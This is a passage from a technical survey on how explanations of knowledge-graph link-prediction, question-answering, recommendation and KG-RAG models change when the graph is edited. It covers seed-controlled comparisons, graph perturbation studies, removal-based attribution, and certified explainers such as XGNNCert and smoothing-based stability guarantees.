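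Using the same seed before and after the edit isn't enough. Deleting one triple changes how the program shuffles the rest and which false triples it draws, so the two runs soon diverge. Instead, a researcher can train several models on each graph and ask whether explanations differ more between the graphs than within them:

1. Train five models on the old graph and five on the edited one, with different seeds but the same settings and type of processor.
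2. Check how many models on each side still make the prediction, report both numbers, and continue with those that do.
3. Run the explainer on each model, with a new seed each time if the explainer uses randomness.
4. Calculate the average top-k overlap between explanations from the old graph ($W$), between those from the edited graph ($W'$), and between pairs with one from each ($B$).

The change due to the edit is then

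$$E=\frac{W+W'}{2}-B$$

The numbers in the next table are invented. In this case, Drug A has many more triples than the four in the running example, each explanation lists ten triples, and all ten models predict Disease D.

| | Add Drug B's manufacturer | Delete (Protein P, drives, Disease D) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within the old graph, $W$ | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Overlap within the edited graph, $W'$ | 0.60 | 0.64 |
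| Overlap between the graphs, $B$ | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Change due to the edit, $E$ | 0.03 | 0.28 |

A researcher who trained one model before the first edit and one after it would typically find that 42% of the explanation had changed, almost entirely because of seed variation. For the second edit, a large part of the change is due to the edit itself.

To test whether chance could produce the same value of $E$, the researcher can calculate $E$ for each of the 126 ways to divide the ten models into two groups of five. If the real division gives the largest value, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. If 44 of the divisions give a value at least as large as the real one, the probability is 35%, and there is no good evidence of an effect. Three models on each side are too few, because there are only ten ways to divide six models, so the probability can never fall below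 10%.

A random edit is another useful control. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 correct predictions that DistMult had narrowly ranked first on YAGO3-10, a graph of general facts. After they added a random false triple for each and retrained the model, 87.6% stayed first. When CRIAGE chose the false triples to do the most damage, 49.3% stayed first. Both figures include the effect of retraining, so the gap of 38 points is due to the choice of triple. The same comparison would work for explanations. If a real update changes them no more than random edits of the same size do, the update's content probably isn't responsible for the change.

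Users see the total change, whatever its cause. If a company trained and published a new model each month, its users would find that about four of the ten triples in Drug A's explanation had changed after the first edit. They might reasonably conclude that the evidence was different, even though only the seed had changed. Showing how often each triple appears across several runs would let users see which parts of the explanation to rely on.

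A large value of $E$ doesn't show whether the explanation changed correctly. To check, the researcher can remove the newly named triples from the edited graph and retrain with several seeds, then separately do the same for the triples that dropped out of the explanation. If removing the new triples affects the prediction more, the explanation changed correctly.

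## Edits to a graph that a question-answering or recommendation model consults

An embedding model needs retraining before an edit can affect it, but many question-answering and recommendation models read the graph every time they make a prediction. These models can also draw on other information, such as the wording of the question, a user's past choices or what a language model learned in training. They can therefore cite facts from the graph for an answer they would have given without those facts.

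### How attention becomes an explanation

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes how models that use a knowledge graph usually answer multiple-choice questions. For each possible answer, the model finds the entities that the question and answer mention and retrieves the triples that connect them in the graph. It turns the text into one vector and the triples into another, and a small network computes the answer's score from both.

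To build the graph vector, many models give each path between the entities a score $s_p$ and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. The graph vector is the weighted sum of the paths' own vectors:

$$\alpha_p=\frac{e^{s_p}}{\sum_q e^{s_q}},\qquad \mathbf h_{\text{graph}}=\sum_p \alpha_p\,\mathbf h_p$$

Researchers call these weights attention and often present the path with the highest weight as the explanation. Suppose the model scores the protein path at 1 and the Drug B path at 0.5, which gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If an edit adds a third path with a score of 0.5, the weights become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27, even though the scores of the first two paths have not changed.

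Attention weights show only how much each path contributed to the graph vector. They add up to 1 even if the final network doesn't use the graph vector and answers from the text alone. The path with the largest weight could then stay the same through many edits without affecting any answer.

Recommenders similarly compute a vector for each user and item. They score a user-item pair by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The graph contributes to these vectors. For example, a film's vector might include a weighted mixture of the vectors for its director and genre, and the weights serve as the explanation.

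### Altering every triple

Raman and colleagues tested whether such models use a graph as a person would. They trained each model on the original graph, froze it, altered every triple and measured its accuracy again. They used five kinds of edit:

- **Relation swapping** exchanges the relations of two random triples. In the Drug A graph, it could produce (Drug A, treats, Protein P) and (Drug B, inhibits, Disease D).
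- **Relation replacement** gives a triple the relation that a link-prediction model finds least plausible for its two entities.
- **Edge rewiring** replaces a triple's object with an entity that has no link to the subject.
- **Edge deletion** removes random triples until only ten remain in the whole graph.
- **Learned relation replacement** also chooses implausible relations, but uses a program trained by trial and error to choose those that keep the model accurate.

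To measure how far the meaning of the graph had changed, they used the aggregated triple score, or ATS. A link-prediction model trained on the original graph gives every triple in the edited graph $G'$ a plausibility $s_G$ between 0 and 1, and ATS is the average:

$$\text{ATS}(G,G')=\frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{(s,r,o)\in G'} s_G(s,r,o)$$

Two other measures compare structure. Both describe each graph by a list $\mathbf x$ with one number per entity, averaged over the relations, and calculate

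$$\text{similarity}(G,G')=\frac{1}{1+\lVert \mathbf x_G-\mathbf x_{G'}\rVert}$$

SC2D uses each entity's clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible links among its neighbours that exist, and SD2 uses the entity's number of links. Raman and colleagues used only SD2 for the recommenders, because the recommenders' graphs have so few triangles that SC2D is always close to 1.

These measures can miss some edits. ATS doesn't count missing triples, so a graph for one set of questions scored 0.933 after all but ten triples were deleted, compared with 0.940 for the original. Swapping relations doesn't change an entity's total number of links, so by the published formula SD2 should stay at 1 unless the swaps create duplicate triples. The reported value on the same graph was 0.006, so either duplicates had a large effect or the calculation differed from the formula.

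The table shows the percentage of questions that MHGRN, a question-answering model, answers correctly. For RippleNet, a recommender, it shows the percentage of the time that the model ranks an item the user chose above one they didn't, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Graph | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | Last.FM (music) | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 62.0 | 53.4 | 50.8 | 91.3 |
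| Original | 68.0 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 97.5 |
| Relations swapped | 67.3 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 97.5 |
| Relations replaced | 67.6 | 52.2 | 56.2 | 97.5 |
| Edges rewired | 67.0 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 93.4 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 67.6 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 90.2 |
| Learned replacement | 67.7 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 97.3 |

On OpenBookQA, no edit lowered MHGRN's accuracy by more than one percentage point. On CommonsenseQA, the four simpler edits removed all the benefit of the graph, while the learned edits preserved some of it. On the other three datasets, deletion was the most harmful edit and left the models less accurate than those that had never had a graph. On Last.FM, deletion made RippleNet less accurate than guessing.

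The OpenBookQA result is the most damaging for explanations. With ten triples left in the whole graph, almost no question could have had a relevant path, yet MHGRN kept nearly all of its advantage over the model without a graph. This may have happened because most of the advantage did not depend on the graph input. When Raman and colleagues replaced MHGRN's graph vector with zeros in another test, it still scored 66.4, keeping 4.4 points of its 6-point advantage. Training with a graph had presumably changed the rest of the model. On CommonsenseQA, the same test gave a score of 54.0, so the graph vector mattered more there.

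The performance of the recommender KGCN seems to depend on entities having neighbours in the graph, but not on whether those neighbours are correct. KGCN scored 56.0 on Last.FM with the original graph, 55.9 when every entity had random neighbours, and 51.0 after neighbours were deleted. One possible reason for the drop is that an item with no neighbours is unlike anything in KGCN's training data. An explanation method that deletes triples would therefore indicate that the facts about an artist matter to KGCN, while one that replaces them with other facts would indicate that they don't.

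The learned edits are weaker evidence than they appear. The program was rewarded for keeping the model accurate, so it may have found labels that make no sense to people but still help the model reach the right answer. The random edits don't have this problem.

### What people made of the paths

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate MHGRN's top path for each answer choice. They used 30 questions that the model had answered correctly with the original graph and 30 that it had answered correctly with the learned edits. In the original graph, one path that helped answer a question about a man who decided not to print his cards linked *print* to *handwritten* with the relation *antonym*. The edits changed that relation to *not desires*.

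| | CommonsenseQA, original | CommonsenseQA, edited | OpenBookQA, original | OpenBookQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path makes sense (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Path is relevant (0 to 1) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The raters found few of the paths relevant, even those from the original graph. This is partly because the paths included those for wrong answers, which are less likely to be relevant. The raters also agreed only slightly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study therefore can't show much about small differences between the graphs.

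Raman and colleagues suggest that the models may tolerate noise by using whatever signal remains in a damaged graph. They also found that relabelling sometimes corrected mistakes in the original relations. Noise tolerance could explain why relabelling did so little harm, since a relabelled graph still shows which entities are connected, but not the deletion result on OpenBookQA, where hardly any graph remained.

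If a prediction doesn't change when the facts cited for it are deleted, the explanation is in doubt, even if it looks stable. One such case isn't conclusive, because the model may have switched to another route, such as the Drug B route when the protein route breaks. Deleting nearly every triple rules out that possibility, but Raman and colleagues reported overall accuracy, which can stay the same while some answers become right and others become wrong. Testing a particular explanation therefore requires checking whether the answer it explains has changed.

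### Removing part of what a language model reads

Other systems, as described earlier, put retrieved triples in a language model's prompt. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, split the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ into two factors:

$$p(a\mid q,G)\approx p(a\mid q,G^*)\;p(G^*\mid q,G)$$

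$G$ is the whole graph and $G^*$ is the part the system retrieves. An edit can change what the system retrieves, what the language model infers from it, or both.

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers medical exam questions using a graph of 53,411 entities. The system identifies the entities in a question, finds the shortest paths between them and rewrites those paths as text for the language model. The paths can also serve as an explanation, but they can change abruptly when the graph is edited. In the Drug A graph, both routes to Disease D are two triples long. If a curator adds (Drug A, associated with, Disease D), that single triple becomes the shortest path, and both old routes disappear from the explanation.

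To find out which parts of a path matter, the system removes one entity, relation or whole triple at a time and asks the question again. A part counts as important if the model then picks a different option.

In one example, the question was how to classify a baby whose underdeveloped lungs resulted from too little amniotic fluid, caused by missing kidneys. The retrieved path connected the lung condition to the lack of fluid through high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs. With the full path, the model answered "an association". When the system removed either the blood-pressure entity or the relation linking it to the lack of fluid, the model answered "a sequence", the correct term for a chain in which each defect causes the next. The explanation named the blood-pressure condition as the most important factor. Including that condition had led to the wrong answer, though a reader might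 take its importance as support for the answer.

Removing the whole second triple left the answer at "an association", although removing only part of it had changed the answer. Removing only the entity or the relation left a broken phrase in the path, and the model may have reacted to that phrase rather than to the missing fact.

Of the 128 removals that changed an answer on one set of exam questions, 57 removed a whole triple, 41 an entity and 30 a relation. On a second set, 23 of the 37 removals that changed an answer removed a whole triple. These counts include only removals that changed an answer, so they don't show how often a removal does so. The method needed about 20 calls to the language model per question, while RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes words from the retrieved text, needed more than 60.

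Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, use a graded score instead. If $a_0$ is the original answer and $a_p$ is the answer after removing component $p$, the importance of $p$ is

$$\text{Imp}(p)=1-\text{sim}(a_0,a_p)$$

where sim is the similarity between the two answers' vectors. They then divide every score by the highest one for that question. As with attention, something always comes out on top. If removing three irrelevant triples changes the answer's wording by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, their final scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

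On questions about stories and trivia, XGRAG's node scores had an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for RAG-Ex's word scores. F1 combines the share of selected components that are relevant with the share of relevant components that the method selects. Only 22% of the top tenth of XGRAG's edge scores matched the reference ranking, compared with 35% for RAG-Ex when it removed whole sentences.

The reference ranking is open to question because it treats a component as relevant if it resembles the model's own answer. If the question is "What might treat Disease D?" and the answer is "Drug A", Protein P wouldn't count as relevant, even if the model relied on it completely, because it doesn't resemble the answer. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues acknowledge that using similarity this way may introduce bias.

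Duplicate entities, such as "Watch" and "Gold Watch" for the same object, affect these scores in the same way as restated facts. On one story, merging such duplicates raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.71. But F1 was highest, at about 0.83, with a merging threshold so low that many different entities of the same type would probably have merged, so a high F1 here doesn't show that the right entities were merged.

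Both methods remove parts of what the system has already retrieved, without searching the graph again. Their scores show what the language model relied on in the text it was given. If a curator deletes a high-scoring triple from the full graph, the system may retrieve another path and give the same answer.

### Rewording, randomness and memory

An answer's wording can change while its meaning stays the same. If removing an irrelevant triple turns "Drug A" into "According to the graph, Drug A may help", a similarity score will make the triple look important. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues reduce this problem by telling the model not to vary its opening sentence and by leaving raw text out of the prompt. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 0.

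The wording of a question also affects the answer. In tests for *S-Path-RAG* (2026), rewording the questions lowered the F1 of that system's answers by 2.8% and the F1 of a rival, ToG with ChatGPT, by 6.1%. Two users who word the same question differently may therefore get different answers and explanations from the same graph.

Randomness in generation can make attributions less accurate. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues tested how well their explainer, KG-SMILE, picked out the entities that mattered to ten questions about diabetes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, KG-SMILE averaged 0.878 at temperature 0 and 0.744 at temperature 1.

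A language model's memory can keep its answer the same after the supporting facts are removed from the graph. If the model already knows that Paris is the capital of France, removing that triple doesn't change the answer, so the triple gets a score of zero. That score is correct if the model answered from memory. But the triple also gets a zero if the model first read the answer in the graph and relied on memory only after the triple was removed.

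*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates these influences by asking each of 4,028 multiple-choice questions based on Wikidata with five versions of its graph. One version is intact, one lacks a triple that the answer depends on, two contain distracting facts, and one replaces the answer with a false one. The right response is "insufficient information" when the triple is missing, and the false answer when the graph contains it.

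A system that always retrieved from the graph answered 60.9% of the questions correctly when the graph was intact. When the triple was removed, it indicated that it lacked information 54.6% of the time. When the graph was false, it gave the graph's answer only 42.4% of the time. Answering from memory probably accounts for much of that last drop, though some errors would have other causes.

Pham and colleagues then gave the language model guidance about which facts were relevant to the question. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.0% with the intact graph, but fell from 55.4% to 47.4% with the triple missing. The remaining facts were still relevant but no longer enough to support an answer. An attribution that ranks facts by relevance could mislead a reader in the same way after a deletion. Adding a check on whether the graph as a whole supported an answer raised accuracy with the triple missing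 to 67.9%. That figure may overstate how well the check works, because about 99% of the graphs with a missing triple also contained an entity marked "Unknown", which could have revealed the edit.

### Do the attributions persist?

KG-SMILE is an explainer that works much like LIME, using 20 altered copies of the graph. To test whether its attributions stay stable after an edit, Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues added one triple at a time to a graph about diabetes and compared the explanations before and after, using GPT-3.5-turbo as the language model.

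At temperature 0, nine of the ten explanations had a Jaccard similarity of 1.00 and the other had 0.10. At temperature 1, the similarities ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues conclude that explanations are more stable at temperature 0, but the average similarity is 0.91 at both settings, and the largest change occurred at temperature 0.

That large change may have been correct. The question was what insulin-like growth factor receptor binding is associated with, and the new triple directly answered it with type 1 diabetes, so a good explanation should probably include that triple. At temperature 1, the explanation didn't change at all, which is harder to defend.

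Ten edits are too few to say how stable such explanations usually are, and the study did not compare the results with repeated runs on the unedited graph. The weighted sum also seems to fit the changes in the answers too well. Its average squared error was about $10^{-30}$, no more than a computer's rounding error. A sum can usually fit that closely when it has at least as many weights as there are samples, so the match is poor evidence that the weights describe the model.

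Research from 2026 tested edits more carefully, but compared answers rather than attributions. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) studied a language model that explores a graph step by step and cites the entities behind its answer. To limit the effect of memory, the researchers excluded five of their 30 questions because the model could answer them without a graph. For the other 25, they edited the graph and had the model explore it again from the start, so their results include changes in retrieval.

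| Graph | Accuracy | Originally correct answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 19 of 19 |
| Without the cited entities | 36% | 6 of 19 |
| Without as many random entities | 84% | 18 of 19 |
| Without entities visited but not cited | 68% | 17 of 19 |
| With only the cited entities | 68% | 14 of 19 |

The citations identified important evidence, since removing random entities did not do the same damage. Yet six answers stayed correct without any of their cited entities, and five were no longer correct when only the cited entities remained. The model visited about 12 entities per question and cited about two, so it may have used some entities without citing them.

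Requiring the model to submit its evidence for checking before it answered didn't make the citations more complete. That version's accuracy was 80% on the original graph and 28% when only the cited entities remained. With 25 questions, each answer changes accuracy by four percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. Removing random entities also changed 31% of the answers, and without reruns on the original graph it is unclear how much of this was chance.

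Edits can also misdirect a system's search. In tests for *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), plausible false triples led several existing systems away from the intended chain of evidence, and missing triples left gaps in it. When the retrieved path is the explanation, following a different path changes the explanation.

Sometimes the graph changes even though nobody has edited it. Many of these systems use a language model to extract triples from documents, and *ATOM* (2025) found that repeating the extraction on the same paragraphs gave noticeably different facts. Splitting the text into single-fact statements first made the results about 33% more stable. Fixing the temperature may not prevent this variation, since repeated runs in *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) still produced different numbers of entities. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues,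 2025) showed that small changes to the source text can also alter the graph considerably. So if a company rebuilds its graph every month, an explanation could change because one sentence was reworded, or because the extraction gave a different result on the same text.

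## Building explainers with stability guarantees

Testing shows how an explainer responds to the edits tested, but a knowledge graph has far more possible edits than anyone can test. A few researchers have therefore built explainers, or models to go with them, that come with guarantees, though these differ greatly in what they cover.

### The parts of a stability claim

A claim that an explainer is stable can be checked only if it specifies the kind and number of edits, whether the prediction must hold, and how much of the explanation must survive. For example, a checkable claim about Drug A is that if a curator adds or deletes up to three triples, Disease D stays in first place and at least four of the five triples in the explanation remain.

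A stability guarantee could hold on average, for 95% of random edits, or for every possible edit. The last version is the strictest, because an explanation that survives almost every edit can still fail under one.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, define the strictest version for graphs with one kind of edge. Let $f(G)$ be the prediction for graph $G$, and let $E_k(G)$ be the $k$ edges in its explanation. The guarantee for $M$ edits is that

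$$f(G')=f(G)\quad\text{and}\quad |E_k(G)\cap E_k(G')|\ge\lambda\qquad\text{whenever } d(G,G')\le M$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of edges that must survive. A larger $\lambda$ usually means a smaller $M$.

A guarantee for the prediction doesn't cover the explanation. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) makes this point for machine learning in general and notes that methods for certifying predictions are mature while those for explanations barely exist.

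Research on stability guarantees for knowledge graphs has so far concentrated on predictions rather than explanations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a guarantee for TransE, RotatE and ComplEx in which a model votes over many random subgraphs. In its worked example, each subgraph keeps 70% of the triples, 92% of the votes agree, and the prediction is supposed to withstand one edited triple. That seems right for a deletion, after which the winner would keep at least 73% of the votes. An added triple, however, would appear in 70% of the subgraphs, and if it changed the vote in all of them, the winner's share would fall to 28%. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) offers a guarantee against small shifts in the vectors that represent a query, which are not the same as edits to triples.

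### How XGNNCert votes on an explanation

Li and colleagues' method, XGNNCert, does cover explanations. It works with any graph neural network that classifies whole graphs and any explainer that scores edges. It takes many votes and arranges them so that each edit can affect only one vote.

1. **Sort the edges into groups.** A hash function turns the two node numbers of an edge into a large number that looks random but is always the same for that edge. The remainder after dividing by $T$ determines the edge's group. The default is 70 groups.
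2. **Build a hybrid subgraph for each group.** This contains the graph's own edges from that group. It also contains every *possible* edge, real or not, from a random selection of about 30% of the other groups.
3. **Vote on the label.** The network classifies each hybrid subgraph, and the most common label wins.
4. **Vote on the edges.** The explainer scores the edges of each hybrid subgraph that voted for the winning label. An edge gets a vote each time it scores in the top 30%. The $k$ real edges with the most votes form the explanation.
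5. **Work out the guarantee** from the gaps between the vote counts.

The padding in step 2 doesn't depend on which edges the graph has, so adding or deleting an edge changes only the hybrid subgraph for that edge's group, and $M$ edits change at most $M$ hybrid subgraphs. Without the padding, each edge would appear in just one subgraph and could get at most one vote. When Li and colleagues left out the padding, the share of correct edges in the explanations fell from 0.725 to 0.053 on SG+House, a set of artificial graphs in which a house-shaped pattern explains the label.

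Here is an invented vote count for 70 hybrid subgraphs and an explanation of five edges:

| | Votes |
|---|---|
| Winning label and runner-up | 60, 10 |
| The five edges in the explanation | 19, 17, 16, 13, 11 |
| Other edges in the graph | 6, 5, 4, 2 |
| Strongest edges not in the graph | 10, 9, 8, 5 |

Each edit can move one vote from the winning label to the runner-up. In the worst case, the winning label still leads 36 to 34 after 24 edits, so up to 24 edits cannot change the label.

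The requirement that at least two of the five edges survive can fail only if four outsiders enter the top five and one of the two strongest edges drops out. The weaker of those two has 17 votes. An attacker could add the absent edges with 10, 9 and 8 votes, which would make the edge with 6 votes the fourth-strongest outsider. Each edit narrows the 11-vote gap by at most two, so the stronger edge would still lead by at least 12 to 11 after five edits but could trail 11 to 12 after six. The guarantee is the smaller of the two limits, so it covers five edits. If all five edges had to survive, it would cover none, because the weakest has 11 votes and the strongest absent edge has 10.

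In general, ignoring ties, $M$ edits are safe if

$$n_y-n_b>2M\quad\text{and}\quad n_l-n_h>2M$$

where $n_y$ and $n_b$ are the votes for the top two labels, $n_l$ is the vote count of the $\lambda$-th strongest edge in the explanation, and $n_h$ is that of the $(k-\lambda+1)$-th strongest outsider, counting the $M$ strongest absent edges.

On SG+House, Li and colleagues report that at least two of the five true explanatory edges are certain to survive when an average of 6.2 edges change. (Their description of the dataset lists six edges in the pattern.) This is a large edit, since the graphs average about 16 edges. The proof assumes that the explanation was right before the edit, and if it was wrong, the guarantee preserves wrong edges instead of true ones.

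They also attacked the method with the worst-case edits from their earlier study. Two edits changed between 0% and 7.4% of the explanation, depending on the dataset. For V-InfoR, an explainer designed for corrupted graphs, the range was 48% to 84%.

The protection lowers accuracy even on unedited graphs, as the table shows for PGExplainer with a GCN and 70 groups. In the benzene and fluoride–carbonyl datasets, the network classifies real molecules by whether they contain those chemical structures.

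| | Explanation, original | Explanation, XGNNCert | Prediction, original | Prediction, XGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG+House | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| Benzene | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.758 | 0.723 |
| Fluoride–carbonyl | 0.531 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Li and colleagues conclude that XGNNCert maintains accuracy. This is a fair description of the results on the first dataset but overstates those on the third, where the explanations lost 30% of their accuracy. Using more groups generally strengthens the guarantee, but explanation accuracy on SG+House dropped to 0.673 with 90 groups.

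### Where the XGNNCert guarantee stops

XGNNCert can't provide a guarantee for a model already in use, because it replaces that model with a specially trained network and explains the outcome of the vote. The network needs this training because one trained only on ordinary graphs misclassified 35% to 65% of the hybrid subgraphs in a version with 30 groups. XGNNCert also requires an explainer that gives the same answer every time. Li and colleagues left out GNNExplainer because 37% to 77% of the edges it selected changed between runs.

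The stability also comes partly from votes that the graph's edges can't affect. If a graph has 16 edges and there are 70 groups, at least 54 of the hybrid subgraphs contain nothing but padding, so their votes depend on the nodes and their features. In the hypothetical count above, deleting all 16 edges would leave the winner ahead by at least 44 to 26. Such a model is stable under edits because it hardly uses the graph's structure, so edges are a poor way to explain its predictions.

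The guarantee doesn't cover several ordinary updates. The proof assumes that an attacker never deletes an edge of the explanation because people would notice, but curators delete such edges for good reasons. The proof also assumes that the nodes stay the same. If a curator adds Drug B's manufacturer as a new entity, every hybrid subgraph may gain new possible edges.

Renumbering the nodes can also change the result, because the groups depend on the node numbers. Across five random node orderings of the real molecules, the accuracy of the explanations varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.007 for benzene and 0.037 for fluoride–carbonyl. However, equally accurate explanations can contain different edges. In a knowledge graph, hashing permanent identifiers instead of row numbers could avoid most of this problem.

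The proof doesn't cover relation types. A version for knowledge graphs could hash the two entities and ignore the relation, so that relabelling *drives* as *associated with* would change only one hybrid subgraph. A triple and its inverse would then also belong to the same group. But in the earlier example of a graph with two billion possible triples, padding would bring each hybrid subgraph to about 600 million triples, almost all of them false. Restricting the padding to plausible triples near the prediction would help. Li and colleagues also say that predictions about single nodes or edges, which include link prediction, would need a different way of dividing the graph, because every subgraph would have to contain the node or pair being predicted.

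### RCExplainer and shared decision regions

RCExplainer is older and needs much less computation, but it has no stability guarantee. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021). They blamed instability on fitting each graph separately, which makes an explainer pick up that graph's noise, so they designed RCExplainer to look for reasons that apply to many graphs.

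A graph neural network that classifies graphs first turns each graph into a vector. In the networks studied with RCExplainer, the remaining layers divide the space of vectors into regions with flat boundaries, and all the graphs in a region get the same label. There are too many boundaries to list, so RCExplainer samples some. It then selects a few that enclose many training graphs with one label and as few as possible with any other.

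Next, it trains a small network to choose edges with two aims. The chosen edges alone should keep the graph inside its region, and the graph without them should fall outside. If $B_i(G)$ is positive on one side of boundary $i$ and negative on the other, the two parts of the loss are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{same}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma\bigl(-B_i(G)\,B_i(G_{\text{chosen}})\bigr),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{opp}}=\min_i\,\sigma\bigl(B_i(G)\,B_i(G_{\text{rest}})\bigr)$$

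where $m$ is the number of boundaries and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The first part is small when the chosen edges put the graph on its original side of every boundary. The second is small when the remaining edges put it on the other side of at least one.

Explanations can still tie under these aims. In the Drug A graph, if either route is enough by itself, the smallest sets that meet both aims contain one complete route plus one triple from the other. There are four such sets, all equally good.

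Bajaj and colleagues tested their method, RCExplainer, against others by adding noise to features and edges. They kept only the altered graphs whose prediction stayed the same, then measured how well the new scores picked out the original top eight edges. RCExplainer did best on all three datasets, though PGExplainer came close on one. A version without the decision boundaries did worse, which suggests that the gain came partly from the boundaries and not only from training one network for all graphs.

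RCExplainer had mixed results in later tests. It was among the most stable explainers in *GNNX-BENCH* and beat its rivals at finding counterfactuals on most datasets, but it found none for 40% to 96% of the graphs, depending on the dataset. On Mutag, a small set of molecules, it found none after noise was added to 10% of the nodes' features, although on the larger Mutagenicity set the failure rate rose only from 40% to about 50%. Li and colleagues say that RCExplainer fails against worst-case edits, but their published results for that attack cover V-InfoR, not RCExplainer.

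*Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) points out that RCExplainer considers only edge removals. RCExplainer couldn't be used to show that Drug A would no longer rank first if someone added a triple about a dangerous side effect. Bajaj and colleagues leave link prediction to future work.

### Guarantees that an explanation remains sufficient

Another kind of guarantee concerns the prediction a model makes from the explanation, rather than whether the explainer would return the same explanation again. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) opens with an image of a goldfish that a model still classifies correctly when given only the quarter an explainer marked as important. Adding back a single patch changes the model's answer to "axolotl", so the marked quarter is a weak explanation of why the model chose "goldfish".

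For a knowledge graph, let $A$ be the triples in the explanation and $f(S)$ the model's top answer when it reads only the triples in $S$. The explanation has hard stability with radius $r$ if

$$f(B)=f(A)\quad\text{for every } B \text{ with } A\subseteq B\subseteq G \text{ and } |B\setminus A|\le r$$

This condition means that adding any selection of up to $r$ other triples from the graph to the explanation does not change the model's answer. A separate check must confirm that $f(A)$ matches the model's original answer. An explanation that includes the whole graph always passes, so a stability radius means little without the explanation's length.

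Xue and colleagues get this guarantee by changing the model. Their smoothed version averages the original's output over many copies of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability $q$. A feature missing from most copies can't affect the average much, so adding or removing one changes the probability of any answer by at most $q$. If the top two answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ when the model reads only the explanation, the guaranteed radius is

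$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2q}$$

With $q=0.25$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 1.6, so the guarantee covers one feature. Even for a perfectly confident model, it would cover at most two. The same formula, applied to the full input, gives the number of features outside the explanation that someone could delete without changing the answer.

Smoothing weakens predictions that need several facts together. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that it multiplies the joint effect of $m$ features by $q^m$. Each route in the Drug A graph needs two triples, so the score of Disease D falls from 0.9 to 0.30 with $q=0.5$ and to 0.08 with $q=0.25$. Other diseases' scores would fall too, but those that depend on a single triple would fall less, and one of them might move into first place. Xue and colleagues found that accuracy on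 images and tweets dropped as smoothing increased, especially for the image model ResNet50.

Jin and colleagues avoid the need for smoothing by making a weaker promise. Soft stability is the probability that the answer survives a random addition:

$$\tau_r=\Pr\bigl[f(B)=f(A)\bigr]$$

where $B$ is equally likely to be any of the sets that the hard version covers. To estimate it, they draw $N$ such sets at random, run the model on each, and count how often the answer stays the same. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if

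$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating the stability rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 samples, however large the graph is. If Disease D stays first in 701 of them, the stability rate is probably between 0.90 and 1.

Fewer samples are enough when every sample keeps the answer. With $N\ge\ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, or 59 samples for $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the additions would change the answer. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but it shows only that harmful additions are rare, not that none exist.

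On a large graph, the sampling also gives little information about small additions. If the neighbourhood has 1,000 triples, the explanation has four, and $r$ is 5, about 99.5% of the samples add exactly five triples, because there are far more ways to choose five than four or fewer. To test single additions, it is better to try each of the 996 remaining triples.

The experiments used images and tweets. For image models, LIME and SHAP explanations had higher stability rates than gradient-based ones, while on tweets the methods differed less clearly. Mild smoothing, with $q$ at 0.5 or more, often improved stability with little loss of accuracy.

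With this kind of guarantee for triples, a biologist would know that the protein route is enough to support Disease D even when the model also receives some of the rest of the graph. If a curator deletes facts outside the explanation, the protein route is still sufficient on its own, provided the model is frozen. But the explainer might now return the Drug B route instead, and both explanations could be stable in this sense. The guarantee does not cover new facts, because every triple in $B$ is already in the graph. A researcher could also sample plausible missing triples, perhaps from later revisions of similar graphs.

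The result also depends on how triples are left out. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) distinguishes blocking an edge's message from deleting the edge, and the two can give the same explanation different scores. If Drug A resembles both Drug B and Drug C, and the model averages their messages, blocking Drug C's message leaves Drug B with half the weight, while deleting the triple that links Drug A to Drug C gives Drug B all of it. An embedding model has to be retrained when triples are left out, so 738 samples would take 738 training runs or an approximation of them.

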